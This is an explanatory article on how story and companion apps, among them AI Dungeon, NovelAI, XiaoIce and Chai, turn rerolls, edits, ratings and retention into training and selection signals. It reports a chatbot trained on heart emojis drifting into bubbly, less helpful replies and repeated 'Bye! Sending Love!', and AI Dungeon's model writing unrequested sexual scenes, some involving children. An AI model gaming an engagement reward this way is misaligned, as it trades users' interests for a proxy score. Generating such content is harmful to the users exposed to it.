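# Story and companion apps trained on user engagement, from AI Dungeon to Character.AI

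## What these apps are and how user actions become training signals

In interactive fiction, roleplay and companion apps, a person writes a story or carries on a conversation with a large language model (a program that generates text word by word). The user can rewrite a reply, rate it, ask for a different one or close the app, and the company behind the app can log each of these actions. An action is an engagement signal if a company uses it to judge a model's replies. Several companies have used engagement signals to choose between models, and some have trained models on them.

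"Training on user data" covers several practices that are easy to confuse. A company may train its model on text that users or a fan community wrote, or on users' reactions to text that the model wrote. It may also choose between two finished versions, without training the model further, based on which one keeps people in the app longer. Training on stories teaches a model their subjects and style, while training on reactions moves it toward whatever drew those reactions, which can include things no user ever typed.

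### Text adventures, co-writing tools and companion chats

In a text adventure, the player controls a character and the model narrates. According to AI Dungeon's help pages, Do has the character act, Say has the character speak, Story lets the player write narration, and Continue asks for more text without player input.

A co-writing tool looks more like a word processor. NovelAI shows one page of prose that the user and the model take turns extending. According to the guide to NovelAI's *Editor*, the model's words appear in white, the user's in blue, and the user's changes to the model's words in pink. The program saves every version in a branching history.

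A companion app, such as Replika, Chai or Character.AI, mainly offers ongoing conversation with an AI character that acts as a friend, partner or fictional figure. These apps overlap with interactive fiction. According to the technology news site 404 Media, people have used Character.AI for companionship, romance, entertainment and roleplay. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), a study of Reddit posts by people who felt addicted to chatbots, counted 125 cases centered on roleplay and 86 on companionship. Some cases fit both types, and the three coders chose the main one through discussion.

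An exchange works much the same way in all of these apps. Suppose a player writes that she pushes open a chapel door, and the model replies that a priest stands inside holding a lantern. She can write her next move or reroll, which means asking for another version of the same reply (the apps call this retry, regenerate or swipe). She can also edit the text to change the priest into a child, rate the reply with stars if the app asks, or stop playing.

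### Why companies look to users for a verdict

A story has no correct answer to check a model's output against, as a math problem does. *STORIUM* (2020), a dataset and test platform built from an online storytelling community, describes story generation as underspecified because a vast number of different stories can follow from one opening. It also reports that neither crowd ratings nor automatic scores judged long creative text reliably. The older automatic scores count how many words a reply shares with a reference text. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, a paper from the company Chai, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) object that such scores penalize a creative reply for being unlike the reference. They also argue that paid annotators, who are slow and expensive, struggle to rank replies by how engaging they are.

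An alternative is to have a strong language model judge the replies. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on whether they could tell from a conversation if the real user had been satisfied. The conversations came from a Chinese assistant that people use for chat and roleplay as well as for information. The best model was right 75.3% of the time but identified only 61.5% of the replies that had left users dissatisfied, and all 26 leaned toward predicting satisfaction. A model that the team trained on actual user feedback identified 72.4%. This modest lead suggests that user reactions still provide information that a model's general ability does not.

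### What each action shows and leaves open

The most common signal is continuation. If the user sends another message after a reply, the company takes this as a sign that the reply was good enough. This signal requires no extra effort from the user and exists for nearly every reply, but it is weak evidence. A user who replies "OK" has continued, yet the designers of XiaoIce, an early Microsoft chatbot, treated messages such as "OK" and "go on" as signs of boredom. Hong and colleagues counted a continuation as negative if it arrived within thirty seconds and too soon, given the length of the reply, for the user to have read it properly.

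A reroll often means the user rejected the reply, but a player who liked it may still want to see what else could have happened. AI Dungeon recommends its related Undo button both for incoherent or looping text and for players who want to go back and try another route. The meaning of a reroll also depends on how many a user gets. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Character.AI would cap the number of swipes for free users. Someone with a limited supply has reason to save them for replies she really dislikes, so reroll rates from before and after such a change do not measure quite the same thing.

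What a company can learn from the button also depends on how it works. A plain retry replaces the old reply, so the log shows little more than that the user rejected the first version. A swipe keeps the versions side by side and lets the user move between them before going on, so the log also shows which one she kept. AI Dungeon stores repeated retries in a "Retry Stack", and NovelAI has a History button that lets the writer choose which version to continue from. SillyTavern, an interface that hobbyists connect to a model of their choice, has a swipe button on each message, according to the guide to its *Chatting* screen. If a player looks at five versions of the chapel scene and continues from the third, the company can compare that version with each of the other four, all at the same point in the story. These comparisons are imperfect because people sometimes settle for a version when they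 are tired of looking. Whether a company trains on such records at all varies by app.

Edits carry more information than any button press. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that a single edit supplies a corrected text for the model to imitate, a pair in which the user's version is presumably better than the model's, and a distance between the two that can serve as a penalty. They caution that users may fix only part of a reply, so the corrected text can still be far from a good one. They had writing and coding assistants in mind. Fiction adds another problem, because a player who changes a priest into a child may have had no complaint about the priest and just thought of something better.

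Ratings are the clearest training signal but also the scarcest. Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. Users rarely leave ratings unprompted. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chat assistant for software developers, found a thumbs up or down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Hong and colleagues found 65 clicks on the dislike button in 40,000 sessions, compared with 10,337 cases in which users repeated a request. The few users who leave ratings may not share other users' tastes.

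Ratings can also conflict with whether a conversation continues. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the heart emoji that users of Meta's general assistant can attach to a message. About 0.1% of messages received one, and users often gave it to end a conversation warmly. A rule that rewards continuation would count the same message as a failure because nothing followed it.

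The end of a session is thus hard to interpret, and so is the session's length. Mean conversation length, the average number of user messages per session, rises when people enjoy themselves, but also when they spend ten messages trying to get the model to do what they asked in the first. People may also use an app more than they want to. Of the 197 Reddit entries in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* that reported symptoms, 45 described an inability to cut back, and one described repeatedly deleting and reinstalling the app. These posts can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers searched for people who had it, but they do show that a relapse can appear in an app's records as a satisfied customer's return.

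Companies usually care most about those returns. Retention is the share of new users who are still active a given number of days later, often 30. It is awkward to optimize because a test takes a month, and Irvine and colleagues note that every user has to stay on the same model for the whole period. It is also hard to trace a return visit in week three to any one reply. Companies use continuations, rerolls and ratings as proxies for retention because these signals arrive within minutes and are tied to a particular piece of text.

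### XiaoIce and DialogRPT

Microsoft was optimizing a companion for the length of its conversations well before the current apps existed. It launched XiaoIce in China in May 2014 and later in Japan, the United States, India and Indonesia. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018), Zhou, Li and colleagues proposed measuring a social chatbot's success by conversation-turns per session (CPS), on the reasoning that more turns mean a more engaged user. XiaoIce's first generation averaged 5 turns. The third, in August 2015, averaged 19, and from the fourth onward the average was 23. For comparison, they give 1 to 3 for digital assistants and 9 for conversations between people. The longest session listed in *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) lasted 7,151 turns and more than 29 hours. The team set a 30-minute timeout on sessions so that users in very long conversations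 would have to take breaks for their health.

Zhou and colleagues knew that CPS could mislead. A bot that keeps saying it does not understand and asking what the user means can lengthen a conversation, but few people will want to talk to it again. They therefore averaged CPS over one to six months and also tracked the number of active users. When they tested an emotion-recognition module on the social network Weibo, CPS did not change significantly, but active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months.

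XiaoIce chose each reply from a list of candidates using a ranking program trained mostly on labels that people had assigned by hand. A second Microsoft group used feedback from the public instead. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a ranker named DialogRPT from 133 million pairs of replies on Reddit. In about 88 million of the pairs, both replies were human comments, and the label recorded which one had drawn more direct replies, a longer thread or a higher score of upvotes minus downvotes. The other pairs set a human reply against a random or machine-written one, which trained the ranker to recognize a fitting, human-sounding answer.

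Raw vote counts would have been a misleading training signal, because early comments collect more votes than late ones, and a dull remark in a crowded forum can outscore a good one in a quiet forum. The group therefore compared only replies to the same comment, posted within an hour of each other, with a clear gap in feedback. The ranker gives each reply a score. If two replies score *a* and *b*, it gives the first a probability of exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) of getting more feedback, and training raises this probability for the reply that did. On new threads, the ranker correctly picked the reply with more direct replies 75% of the time, the one that led to a longer thread 70% of the time, and the one with more votes 68% of the time.

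Gao and colleagues also found that thread length and votes were only loosely related, with a rank correlation of 0.33, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. Questions made threads longer, while words like "thanks" and "awesome" tended to go with short ones. This matters for every app that uses conversation length as a target, because a system that keeps people talking will not necessarily produce replies they approve of. Gao's team nevertheless suggested using the ranker's score as a reward for training the chatbot itself.

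### Four ways to use a signal

The lightest use of these signals is the A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares their behavior. The company uses the results only to choose which version to keep, not to train the model. XiaoIce's team, for example, tested a component that changed the subject when the user seemed bored, found over a month that it added 0.5 turns per session to ordinary chat, and reported this as an improvement. Repeated often enough, such choices can still change a product substantially. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) covers fifteen successive versions of a character model, with live A/B tests among the measures of progress.

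In best-of-N selection, the chatbot writes N candidates for every reply, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The reward model is trained to predict how well a reply will be received. The signal used to train it can change which reply the user sees, as DialogRPT's published scores for replies to "I love NLP!" (natural language processing) show. For expected thread length, "Me too!" scores 0.04, an offer of a free textbook 0.41, and "Can you tell me how it works?" 0.70. For expected votes, the textbook offer comes first, with 0.61 against 0.35 for the question. Chai used best-of-N selection with four candidates per reply. The method doesn't change the chatbot's own weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a company can swap the reward model or switch it off at any time.

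Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of text. In the simplest version, a company trains the model only on replies that users continued from without a reroll, so that it writes more like them. If players tend to continue when they find a priest in the chapel and reroll when they find a merchant, priests will be overrepresented in the training set. Users' own words can also enter the training set, since an edited reply is partly the user's writing. This makes it hard to separate training on users' reactions from training on their text.

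Training on users' follow-up messages does not always improve a model. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* describes a method that uses the user's next message to revise an unsatisfactory reply, then trains the model on the revision. This improved personalization and instruction following. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, also used follow-up messages for training and found that the content of the feedback helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

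Reinforcement learning goes furthest because it changes the model itself so that its replies earn higher scores from the reward model. Han and colleagues describe one case in unusual detail. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart. Then, over roughly 10,000 steps, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the highest-scoring replies were used to update the chatbot's weights. Separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and a penalty for straying too far from the original model, constrained the training. The chatbot gradually stops writing the kinds of replies that score poorly, whereas best-of-N selection only discards them and leaves the model unchanged.

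In a live A/B test, a version with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and a version with three times that weight received 28% more. The more heavily weighted version also had a more bubbly tone and lower helpfulness scores. Hearts had often accompanied fond goodbyes, and when the team pushed the optimization too far, the model began repeatedly ending messages with "Bye! Sending Love!"

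## AI Dungeon: community stories as training data and explicit text nobody asked for

Nick Walton built the first version of AI Dungeon at a hackathon in his last year of college, and his Utah startup, Latitude, launched the game in December 2019. It ran on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had made freely available. GPT-2 was trained on many kinds of web pages, so Latitude fine-tuned it for narrating games on about 30 megabytes of stories, or roughly five million words. The company had scraped the stories from chooseyourstory.com, a site where amateur writers publish branching adventures that address the reader as "you".

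Utah Business reported that AI Dungeon had 100,000 players in the first week and, six weeks later, over a million players with more than six million stories.

From the start, AI Dungeon sometimes produced sexual text that players had not asked for. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), some early players cherished the game's fluency with sexual content, but others complained that sex came up unprompted, for example when they mounted a dragon to travel. Within days of the launch, Walton acknowledged that several players had sent him examples that left them "feeling deeply uncomfortable". In the early months, players also reported that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional safe mode, which filtered out suggestions containing certain words. Some players found that the filter improved the erotic writing,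 because the model used more analogies and euphemisms.

In July 2020 Latitude gave paying players a version called Dragon, based on GPT-3, OpenAI's much stronger commercial model. Latitude's *Dragon Model Upgrade* mentions A/B tests and "fine-tuning on AI Dungeon data", which could mean the old adventure stories or text from players' own games. Walton (2020) wrote on Twitter that August that the company fine-tuned on "text adventures", which fits the old stories better but does not rule out players' games. He added that Latitude disabled certain tokens (the words and word pieces a model writes with) to make the text better or safer, and that the model received only about the last 1,000 tokens of a story.

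### How a few stories can change every adventure

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability, based on the text so far, and then picking one. In fine-tuning, the training program runs a passage from the new stories through the model and checks the probability the model gave each token the human author wrote. It then adjusts the model's weights to make those tokens slightly more likely. Mathematically, this lowers the average of −log *p*(next token | text so far) over the whole set of stories.

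Fine-tuning also affects text outside the fine-tuning set, because the same weights produce everything the model writes. Suppose a player pushes open a chapel door, and that chapels hide a cult in 1% of the chapel scenes in GPT-2's original web text but in 10% of those in the adventure stories. Fine-tuning moves the probability of a cult from 1% toward 10%, even though this player's chapel has nothing to do with any of the stories. The shift is larger when the player's text resembles the fine-tuning set. In AI Dungeon, every adventure closely resembled the stories in form, whatever its subject, because both were written in the second person.

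Small probabilities also add up over a long game. If a theme has a 1% chance of appearing on any turn, the chance that it appears at least once in 100 turns is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Once it appears, it is part of the text the model continues from, so it is more likely to appear again until the player deletes the passage or the passage falls outside the 1,000-token window.

Latitude's advice on its current models describes the same effect. *AI Models and their Differences* covers Wayfarer Small 2, which Latitude fine-tuned on harsh, combative adventures. It advises players who want a gentler story to remove the words "dungeon master" from their instructions, because those words lead the model to introduce conflict, but it does not promise that this will work. The words "protagonist" and "main character" can similarly cause the model to return to the second person, which its training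 stories use.

### The filter of April 2021

OpenAI required most GPT-3 customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude. The two companies give different accounts of how that exemption ended. OpenAI told Wired that its new monitoring system had revealed players generating stories about sexual encounters involving children, and that it had asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude says in *OpenAI and Filters* that it learned of such stories among those players had published, and that it started the conversation with OpenAI. By its account, OpenAI then changed its content policy and gave Latitude a choice between building its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked sex between adults and the fantasy violence common in adventure games.

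Latitude chose to build its own filter and, on April 26, 2021, turned it on without telling players. It blocked a lot of harmless text. A mention of an "8-year-old laptop" could set it off. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player said the filter had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle right after a swearword. In another story, the same player was a mother, and the filter kept the game from mentioning her children, even when she hugged them goodbye before work. Other players posted screenshots of text that the filter should have caught but missed.

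The first version also banned players automatically, some of them wrongly. Such mistakes were likely because the game sends the recent story back to the model on every turn, including passages the model wrote. A filter that checks this text can therefore penalize a player for the model's sentence. An anonymous commenter under Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* complained about this. Latitude later admitted that the model's unsafe output had in some instances led to bans for content that players "didn't write".

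Latitude's staff read private stories as well. The company told players that a moderator would stop reading if a flag looked mistaken, but might read the player's other stories if the flag looked correct. Many players had assumed that nobody would see what they wrote. One told Vice that he used the game for fantasies his wife did not share, and another used it to deal with having been sexually assaulted as a child. The game's Google Play rating, once as high as 4.8, dropped to 2.6, and NovelAI launched as an alternative.

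According to Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident*, the company learned on May 27, 2021, a month after the filter's launch, that about 100 clippings of private text from players' stories were on the forum 4chan. The person who posted them worked for Taskup, a contractor to OpenAI's data-labeling vendor. The worker's job was to label text so that OpenAI could identify sexual content involving children. OpenAI had shared AI Dungeon text for this purpose without Latitude's knowledge or permission. The worker also claimed to have information that could identify a player, but never released any. Latitude delayed telling its players, partly on legal advice and partly because OpenAI had to approve its statements. It has since called the delay a mistake.

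Latitude stopped reading players' stories for moderation in August 2021. That month it also agreed with OpenAI to send requests that triggered OpenAI's filter to one of Latitude's own models, so players could continue, though with slower replies. Latitude later switched from OpenAI to another main supplier. Its *About our Premium AI Models* describes a later version of Dragon that ran on Jurassic-2 Mid, a model from AI21.

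### What players found in the training file

While Latitude was banning people over the content of their stories, a critic using the name Aurora, in *AuroraPurgatio*, analyzed a file of stories that Latitude had trained on. The file, text_adventures.txt, had once been in Latitude's public code repository. According to Aurora, Latitude's staff compiled it from 93 stories they picked by hand. Walton had confirmed its use on Twitter on December 7, 2019, writing "Yep that's the data it was trained on." He deleted the file the next day, but the repository's history preserved a copy.

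Aurora searched the file with regular expressions, which are patterns that match strings of letters. The raw counts are on a separate page, and the analysis is mostly excerpts sorted by theme. Two of its ten thematic chapters are about sexual assault, and in one of them the victims are minors. Most of the others are about either abduction, torture and murder, including the murder of children, or hatred of particular groups.

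Counts of this kind show that a subject occurs in the file, but not how much of the file is about it. Aurora argues in the same document that pattern matching could never work as a filter for GPT-3, because the model's text depends on context and not on individual words. The same objection applies to Aurora's own searches, since searching for "child" or "blood" finds innocent scenes as well as cruel ones. The counts would also need to be compared with those from an equal amount of ordinary adventure fiction, where violence is common too. Aurora chose the excerpts from a file of more than 279,000 lines to support the accusation that Latitude was punishing customers for what its own fine-tuning had produced.

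Aurora also tested whether the file still influenced the game in May 2021 by typing in the names of its characters, among them Doctor Kovas, Count Grey and a race of dark elves called the svelk. The models gave them the same roles as in the stories. Players already joked about how often these characters turned up. Because the characters are so distinctive, the matching roles are good evidence that the models had learned from these stories. The test is less informative about how often the stories' themes spread to other adventures, since a name supplied by the player can prompt material the model would rarely produce otherwise. The stories may also have been in GPT-3's original web text.

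Latitude's account partly agrees with Aurora's. Latitude says that community members found unsafe data in the fine-tuning set, that the company should have screened the set better, and that it removed the data and trained a new model. The game still produced unsafe text. Latitude says this was because OpenAI's base model, which it had fine-tuned, also contained unsafe data.

If this is right, the fine-tuning stories cannot have been the only cause, because unsafe text continued after Latitude removed the offending ones. Latitude's account includes no rates from before and after the retraining, so the stories may have caused most of the unwanted text or only a little of it. A proper test would have given the same harmless openings to three versions of GPT-3 (one without fine-tuning, one fine-tuned on the original stories and one on the cleaned set) and counted how often each produced sexual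 or violent text.

The content problems began before GPT-3 arrived. Techdirt's case study dates them to its arrival, but Wired found complaints from December 2019, seven months earlier, when the game still ran on GPT-2. The fine-tuning stories were already in use by then, so they are a plausible cause, but so is the base model, which was trained on unfiltered web text. Suchin Gururangan, a researcher at the University of Washington, had worked on a study that prompted five language models, including some from OpenAI, with text from the web. According to Wired, all five could produce toxic text, even without Latitude's adventure stories.

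No source connects the unwanted text to training on ratings or rerolls. The fine-tuning set consisted of stories that a community had written for another site, before AI Dungeon had any players who could reroll a reply. Players' reactions may have influenced which version of Dragon Latitude released in 2020, since the company ran A/B tests beforehand, but it has not published what it measured in them.

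### How much of the play was sexual

Many players did want sexual stories, and a security flaw gave some idea of how common those stories were. A researcher who goes by AetherDevSecOps found that the flaw exposed every story in the game and used it to download several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April 2021. Wired reported that 31% of a sample of 188,000 adventures contained words suggesting they were sexually explicit. Vice, writing about the same leak, said that roughly half of the game's content was porn.

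Details in Vice's article explain most of the difference. The researcher estimated that about a third of the stories were sexually explicit and about half were NSFW ("not safe for work"), a broader label that Latitude applied to violence and profanity as well as consensual adult content. A third is therefore the better figure for sexual play, and it is close to Wired's 31%.

The figure is still rough. A keyword search counts an adventure with one crude joke the same as a long erotic story, and it misses the euphemisms that players noticed in safe mode. It also counts adventures rather than players, so a few players who start many stories can raise the share considerably.

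A keyword search also can't show whether the player or the model introduced the sexual content. The reporter for Utah Business turned safe mode off and played a princess rescuing her kingdom, and the story soon became extremely graphic. According to the article, most of the pornographic text came from the AI, even if a player might have prompted it. But the model writes most of the words in any AI Dungeon story, because a player can type one line and get a paragraph back. To separate unwanted explicit text from requested text, someone would have to find the first sexual passage in each adventure and check whether the player or the model wrote it.

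### What Latitude collects from players now

Latitude has since changed its approach to private play. In *How does content moderation work?*, it promises not to flag, suspend or ban players for anything they do in unpublished single-player games. Instead, it tries to stop the model from producing text that sexually exploits children, a policy it calls the Walls Approach.

Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?*, a help page from 2026, says that staff read players' inputs only with permission, when a player needs support, or when a player submits feedback through a setting called "Improve the AI". Latitude's *Understanding AI Dungeon System Settings* says that the game also sends a story anonymously for review, to improve the filter, if the filter interrupts the story and the player presses a button to continue anyway.

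According to Latitude's *What is "Improve the AI"?*, players who turn on this optional setting occasionally see several replies and choose the best, and Latitude logs the model's inputs and outputs anonymously. This choice is easier to interpret than a reroll because the player has read all the candidates and knows the company is asking which one they prefer.

Latitude also wanted to use less deliberate signals. Its 2023 *Dataset Publication FAQ* announced plans for a public dataset of retry and undo presses, edits, and choices between replies, to help researchers develop ways of training models on implicit feedback. Players had to agree separately to publication, and opting out later would not remove data they had already contributed. Before publishing, Latitude intended to remove sexual material, extreme violence, drug use and several other kinds of unsafe text. If people still played as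 they had in 2021, this would exclude a large part of the game's use, and a model trained on the rest would learn what makes players retry mainly from tamer adventures.

### How Latitude trains and chooses its models

Much of the fine-tuning text for Latitude's recent models comes from other language models. Latitude created training adventures for the original Wayfarer by having one model narrate and another play the user. Neither had access to the other's underlying logic, so the simulated player could surprise the narrator. Latitude's *Wayfarer 2 12B* explains that these games began from scenarios people had published on AI Dungeon, and that five types of simulated player went through each one. The community's writing therefore still enters the training data, as openings for adventures that language models write.

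Some models also learn from users' preferences. Latitude's *Muse-12B* describes a model that the company first fine-tuned on adventures, emotional narratives and roleplay, then trained with two rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Each reply gets a score of β · log(*p*_new / *p*_old), where *p*_new is the reply's probability under the current model, *p*_old is its probability before this round of training, and β is a constant that controls how closely the model stays to its earlier version. If the preferred reply scores *a* and the rejected one *b*, training raises exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)). DialogRPT's training raises the same expression, but DPO changes the model that writes the replies.

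Latitude used human-written text in Muse's first round of DPO to improve its style, and what it calls "Reward Model User Preference Data" in the second. The name suggests that a reward model trained on users' choices sorted sample replies into better and worse ones, and that Muse was then trained on the resulting pairs. The choices players make under "Improve the AI" are a plausible source, though the model's description does not name one. Latitude's *Harbinger-24B* lists the same kind of data for a larger model, and the company says the method reduces clichés and makes characters more consistent.

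Even after preference training, Harbinger has a "tendency toward dark or mature themes", which Latitude gives players tips for toning down. Latitude says the preference stage made the model's stories more coherent while keeping its "unforgiving essence", so the tendency most likely comes from the earlier fine-tuning on unforgiving adventures of the Wayfarer type.

Latitude's *Equinox-31B* describes a 2026 model that the company built from Google's Gemma 4 using only fine-tuning on example texts, without a preference stage. Latitude combined the dark adventures from Wayfarer 2 with quiet stories about everyday life, and it advertises the balance between them as the model's main feature. In 2019, the mix of themes depended on which 93 stories the company picked.

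Latitude relies more openly on players' behavior when it decides which models to offer. In *Making MythoMax the main free model in AI Dungeon*, it justified replacing an older model, Griffin, by reporting that more than 80% of survey respondents preferred MythoMax and a similar model, Tiefighter, for free play. It also reported that six times as many players were using one of those two as Griffin, and that in preference tests players chose MythoMax's replies 50% more often than Griffin's. Latitude's *AI Versions and Updates* reports that a new version of its Dragon model did 5–10% better than the existing one in blind tests in August 2023.

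By 2026 Latitude was also using retention to choose models. For players who do not want to pick a model, it offers Dynamic Small and Dynamic Large, which switch at random between several models to reduce repetition. Latitude says it chooses these models based on "feedback and player engagement and retention metrics". It does not list them, because it constantly experiments with different combinations. This selection can favor a model because people play longer with it. Players in these modes get replies from several models, often within one adventure, so a return visit weeks later is evidence about the combination but only weak evidence about any single model in it.

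## NovelAI: a story platform that says it does not train on users' stories

Players who left AI Dungeon in 2021 over its filter and its reading of private stories soon had an alternative in NovelAI. AI Apps for Authors' *NovelAI* traces the platform's founders to AI Dungeon's community. Their company, Anlatan, launched in late April, just as Latitude's filter reached players, and opened a public beta on June 16. According to a promotional case study by CoreWeave, which rents computers to NovelAI, the team had a working prototype within two days of starting to work together. Within three months, NovelAI had 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 active subscribers. Newcomers could load their old files and continue with the same characters.

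### What NovelAI promises

NovelAI says in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, "We can not access or read your stories." By default, the user's browser encrypts each story before sending it to NovelAI's servers. According to *Privacy and Security*, an unofficial user guide, logging in creates a key on the user's device that opens an encrypted file containing a separate key for each story, so the servers hold only scrambled text. Unofficial accounts disagree about which cipher NovelAI uses, but they agree that the company does not hold the keys. Users who reset a forgotten password lose every story stored on the servers, which supports this.

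A model cannot continue an encrypted story, so for each continuation the browser sends part of the story in readable form over a secure connection. NovelAI promises not to store or log this text, but users cannot verify that. AI Dungeon argues in its help pages that encryption keys held by users add little security for this reason, and that thousands of players would have lost their stories under such a system.

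The argument is sound for text sent to the model, but weaker for the archive of finished stories. The flaw that exposed AI Dungeon's stories in 2021 would have exposed only scrambled text in NovelAI's storage. The leak through OpenAI's labeling contractor was different, because OpenAI already had the text in readable form. NovelAI's users depend on the company's promise not to log to protect them from that kind of leak, and on its practice of running its models itself instead of sending stories to an outside provider.

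The FAQ has no separate promise not to train on stories, but its other promises imply one, since a company cannot train on text it neither reads nor keeps. The terms of service allow logging if the user agrees to it. *You are not being tracked* (ChemicalSkylines, 2022) quotes section 6.5: "We do not log the content of your requests without your explicit consent." *You maintain ownership of your content* (HeaderOvershoot, 2022) records that the terms also let users keep ownership of what they write, although ownership alone would not stop a company from training on text it could read.

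Section 6.5 covers the content of requests, so NovelAI could count retries for each text model without breaking this promise. It evidently tracks some usage, because it removed a slider from its image generator in May 2024 partly for "low usage". A count of retries might show that one model annoys people more than another, but not which sentences annoyed them, and training on retries requires those sentences.

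Even this much restraint is unusual among chatbot makers. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined six American developers and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default, and that four appear to include children's chats.

### Chosen books and user controls

Instead of users' stories, NovelAI uses a dataset that its staff collect and clean from many kinds of written work. The company says the dataset is more than 6 gigabytes, about 200 times as much text as the file of adventures used to train the first AI Dungeon. Users can still influence the models somewhat by suggesting books or fan fiction and helping with the cleaning, but staff decide case by case what goes in.

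NovelAI has no plans to publish its fine-tuning data, so no outsider can search it as Aurora searched AI Dungeon's. This matters because Latitude's staff had also picked their 93 stories by hand, and hand-picking keeps out only what the people doing it notice and object to.

NovelAI also lets writers adjust the model within a single story. Some settings change how the program picks the next token. The model gives each candidate a score *z*, and in the standard method the candidate's probability is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the randomness setting. Raising *T* gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. Other settings exclude the least likely tokens. Top-k, for example, keeps only the *k* most likely tokens, while nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Phrase Bias makes particular words more or less likely. If it adds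 1 to the score of "merchant" while *T* is 1, the odds of "merchant" relative to any other word rise by a factor of about 2.7.

Other controls work by adding text to what the model reads. A writer who doesn't want the model to put cults in chapels can say so in Memory, which stays near the top. She can also write a lorebook entry about her chapel with the keyword "chapel", and the program will insert it when that word appears in the story. According to *Changes from Previous Models to GLM*, an unofficial guide to a model that NovelAI adopted in 2025, the program by default searches the last 150,000 characters for keywords and places a matching entry about 8,000 characters from the end. The Author's Note goes only a few lines from the end, where it tends to affect the next sentence more strongly. The guide also says that the options for positioning lorebook entries and most of the sampling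 settings disappeared with this model.

With the older models, writers could also train their own modules, add-ons that steer the model toward a topic or style. *Story Settings*, another unofficial guide, describes modules as data that the program inserts into the AI's memory. A module trained on horror changes only the stories that use it. If a company instead trained its main model on horror fans' rerolls, their preferences would go into the model that everyone shares.

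### From small open models to GLM

NovelAI has mostly built on models that other organizations released openly, according to NovelAI's *Models*. It trained text models from scratch only in 2023.

| Model | Released | Starting point | Parameters (weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calliope | mid-2021 | GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion |
| Sigurd | June 2021 | GPT-J | 6 billion |
| Euterpe | January 2022 | Fairseq | 13 billion |
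| Krake | March 2022 | GPT-NeoX | 20 billion |
| Clio | May 2023 | from scratch | 3 billion |
| Kayra | July 2023 | from scratch | 13 billion |
| Erato | September 2024 | Llama 3 | 70 billion |
| Xialong | March 2026 | GLM-4.6 | 355 billion |

After Kayra, Anlatan was working on another model of its own when Meta released Llama 3. NovelAI's *Celebrating 3 Years of Imagined Worlds* (2024) explains that building on Llama made more sense because Meta had already trained it on 15 trillion tokens, compared with about 1.6 trillion for Kayra. Anlatan then trained Llama on hundreds of billions of tokens from its own collection, using more computing power than it had used for Kayra, and fine-tuned the model on stories.

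In September 2025 NovelAI began offering GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, without any fine-tuning, and warned that it might "sometimes behave in undesirable ways". Xialong, the fine-tuned version, followed six months later. NovelAI advertises that Xialong, unlike models trained with reinforcement learning, gives "genuinely different outcomes on retries". The contrast is odd because GLM-4.6 is an instruct model, trained to follow requests, and developers commonly use reinforcement learning for that. The claim is easier to believe if it means that fine-tuning on stories brought back some variety. NovelAI's promises cover only its own users, not any feedback another company may have used before releasing a model.

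NovelAI has published much less than Latitude about how it decides that a new model is better. *Models* describes each release with details such as its size, training data and context window (how much text it can read at once), but gives no survey results or blind comparisons. The best evidence of how the company finds faults is its contact with users on the chat service Discord. One user quoted by CoreWeave said that when people report something broken, "it gets fixed". The release dates of Sigurd fit this account, since an experimental version came out on June 16, 2021, an update followed the next day and the third version came out on June 28. But CoreWeave is a supplier, and its promotional page is unlikely to quote a customer whose complaint was not resolved. Discord also gives the company feedback mainly from people who like to post there.

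### Why NovelAI is not a clean comparison

NovelAI permits sexual writing, and CoreWeave presents the service as offering "limitless freedom of expression". If a NovelAI model writes a sex scene, the user may have asked for it, or the tendency may come from the fine-tuning stories or the underlying model. If the company keeps its promises, it did not come from users' ratings or rerolls. Explicit text in the early AI Dungeon probably also came from users' requests and the training text. NovelAI is good evidence that a story app can produce such text without training on user feedback, but it doesn't show how much that training would add.

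Comparing NovelAI with the other apps cannot isolate the effect of training on engagement signals, because they differ in almost everything else too. Many of NovelAI's first users came because another company had policed their stories, so they probably wanted more sexual and private material than the average player, whatever model they used. BladeRPG's *The Best AI Dungeon Alternatives in 2026* (2026), a comparison by another vendor, lists prose quality, filters and memory as separate reasons for leaving AI Dungeon, and recommends NovelAI to people unhappy with the prose. CoreWeave says authors are NovelAI's largest group of users, ahead of text-adventure players and people looking for companionship. NovelAI also costs $10 to $25 a month, with no free version beyond a trial of 50 text actions, which keeps out most casual players.

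The subscription also changes the company's incentives. NovelAI earns nothing extra when a subscriber writes for another hour, and it pays for the computing. But it loses the monthly fee when someone cancels, so it still has a reason to prefer models that subscribers come back to.

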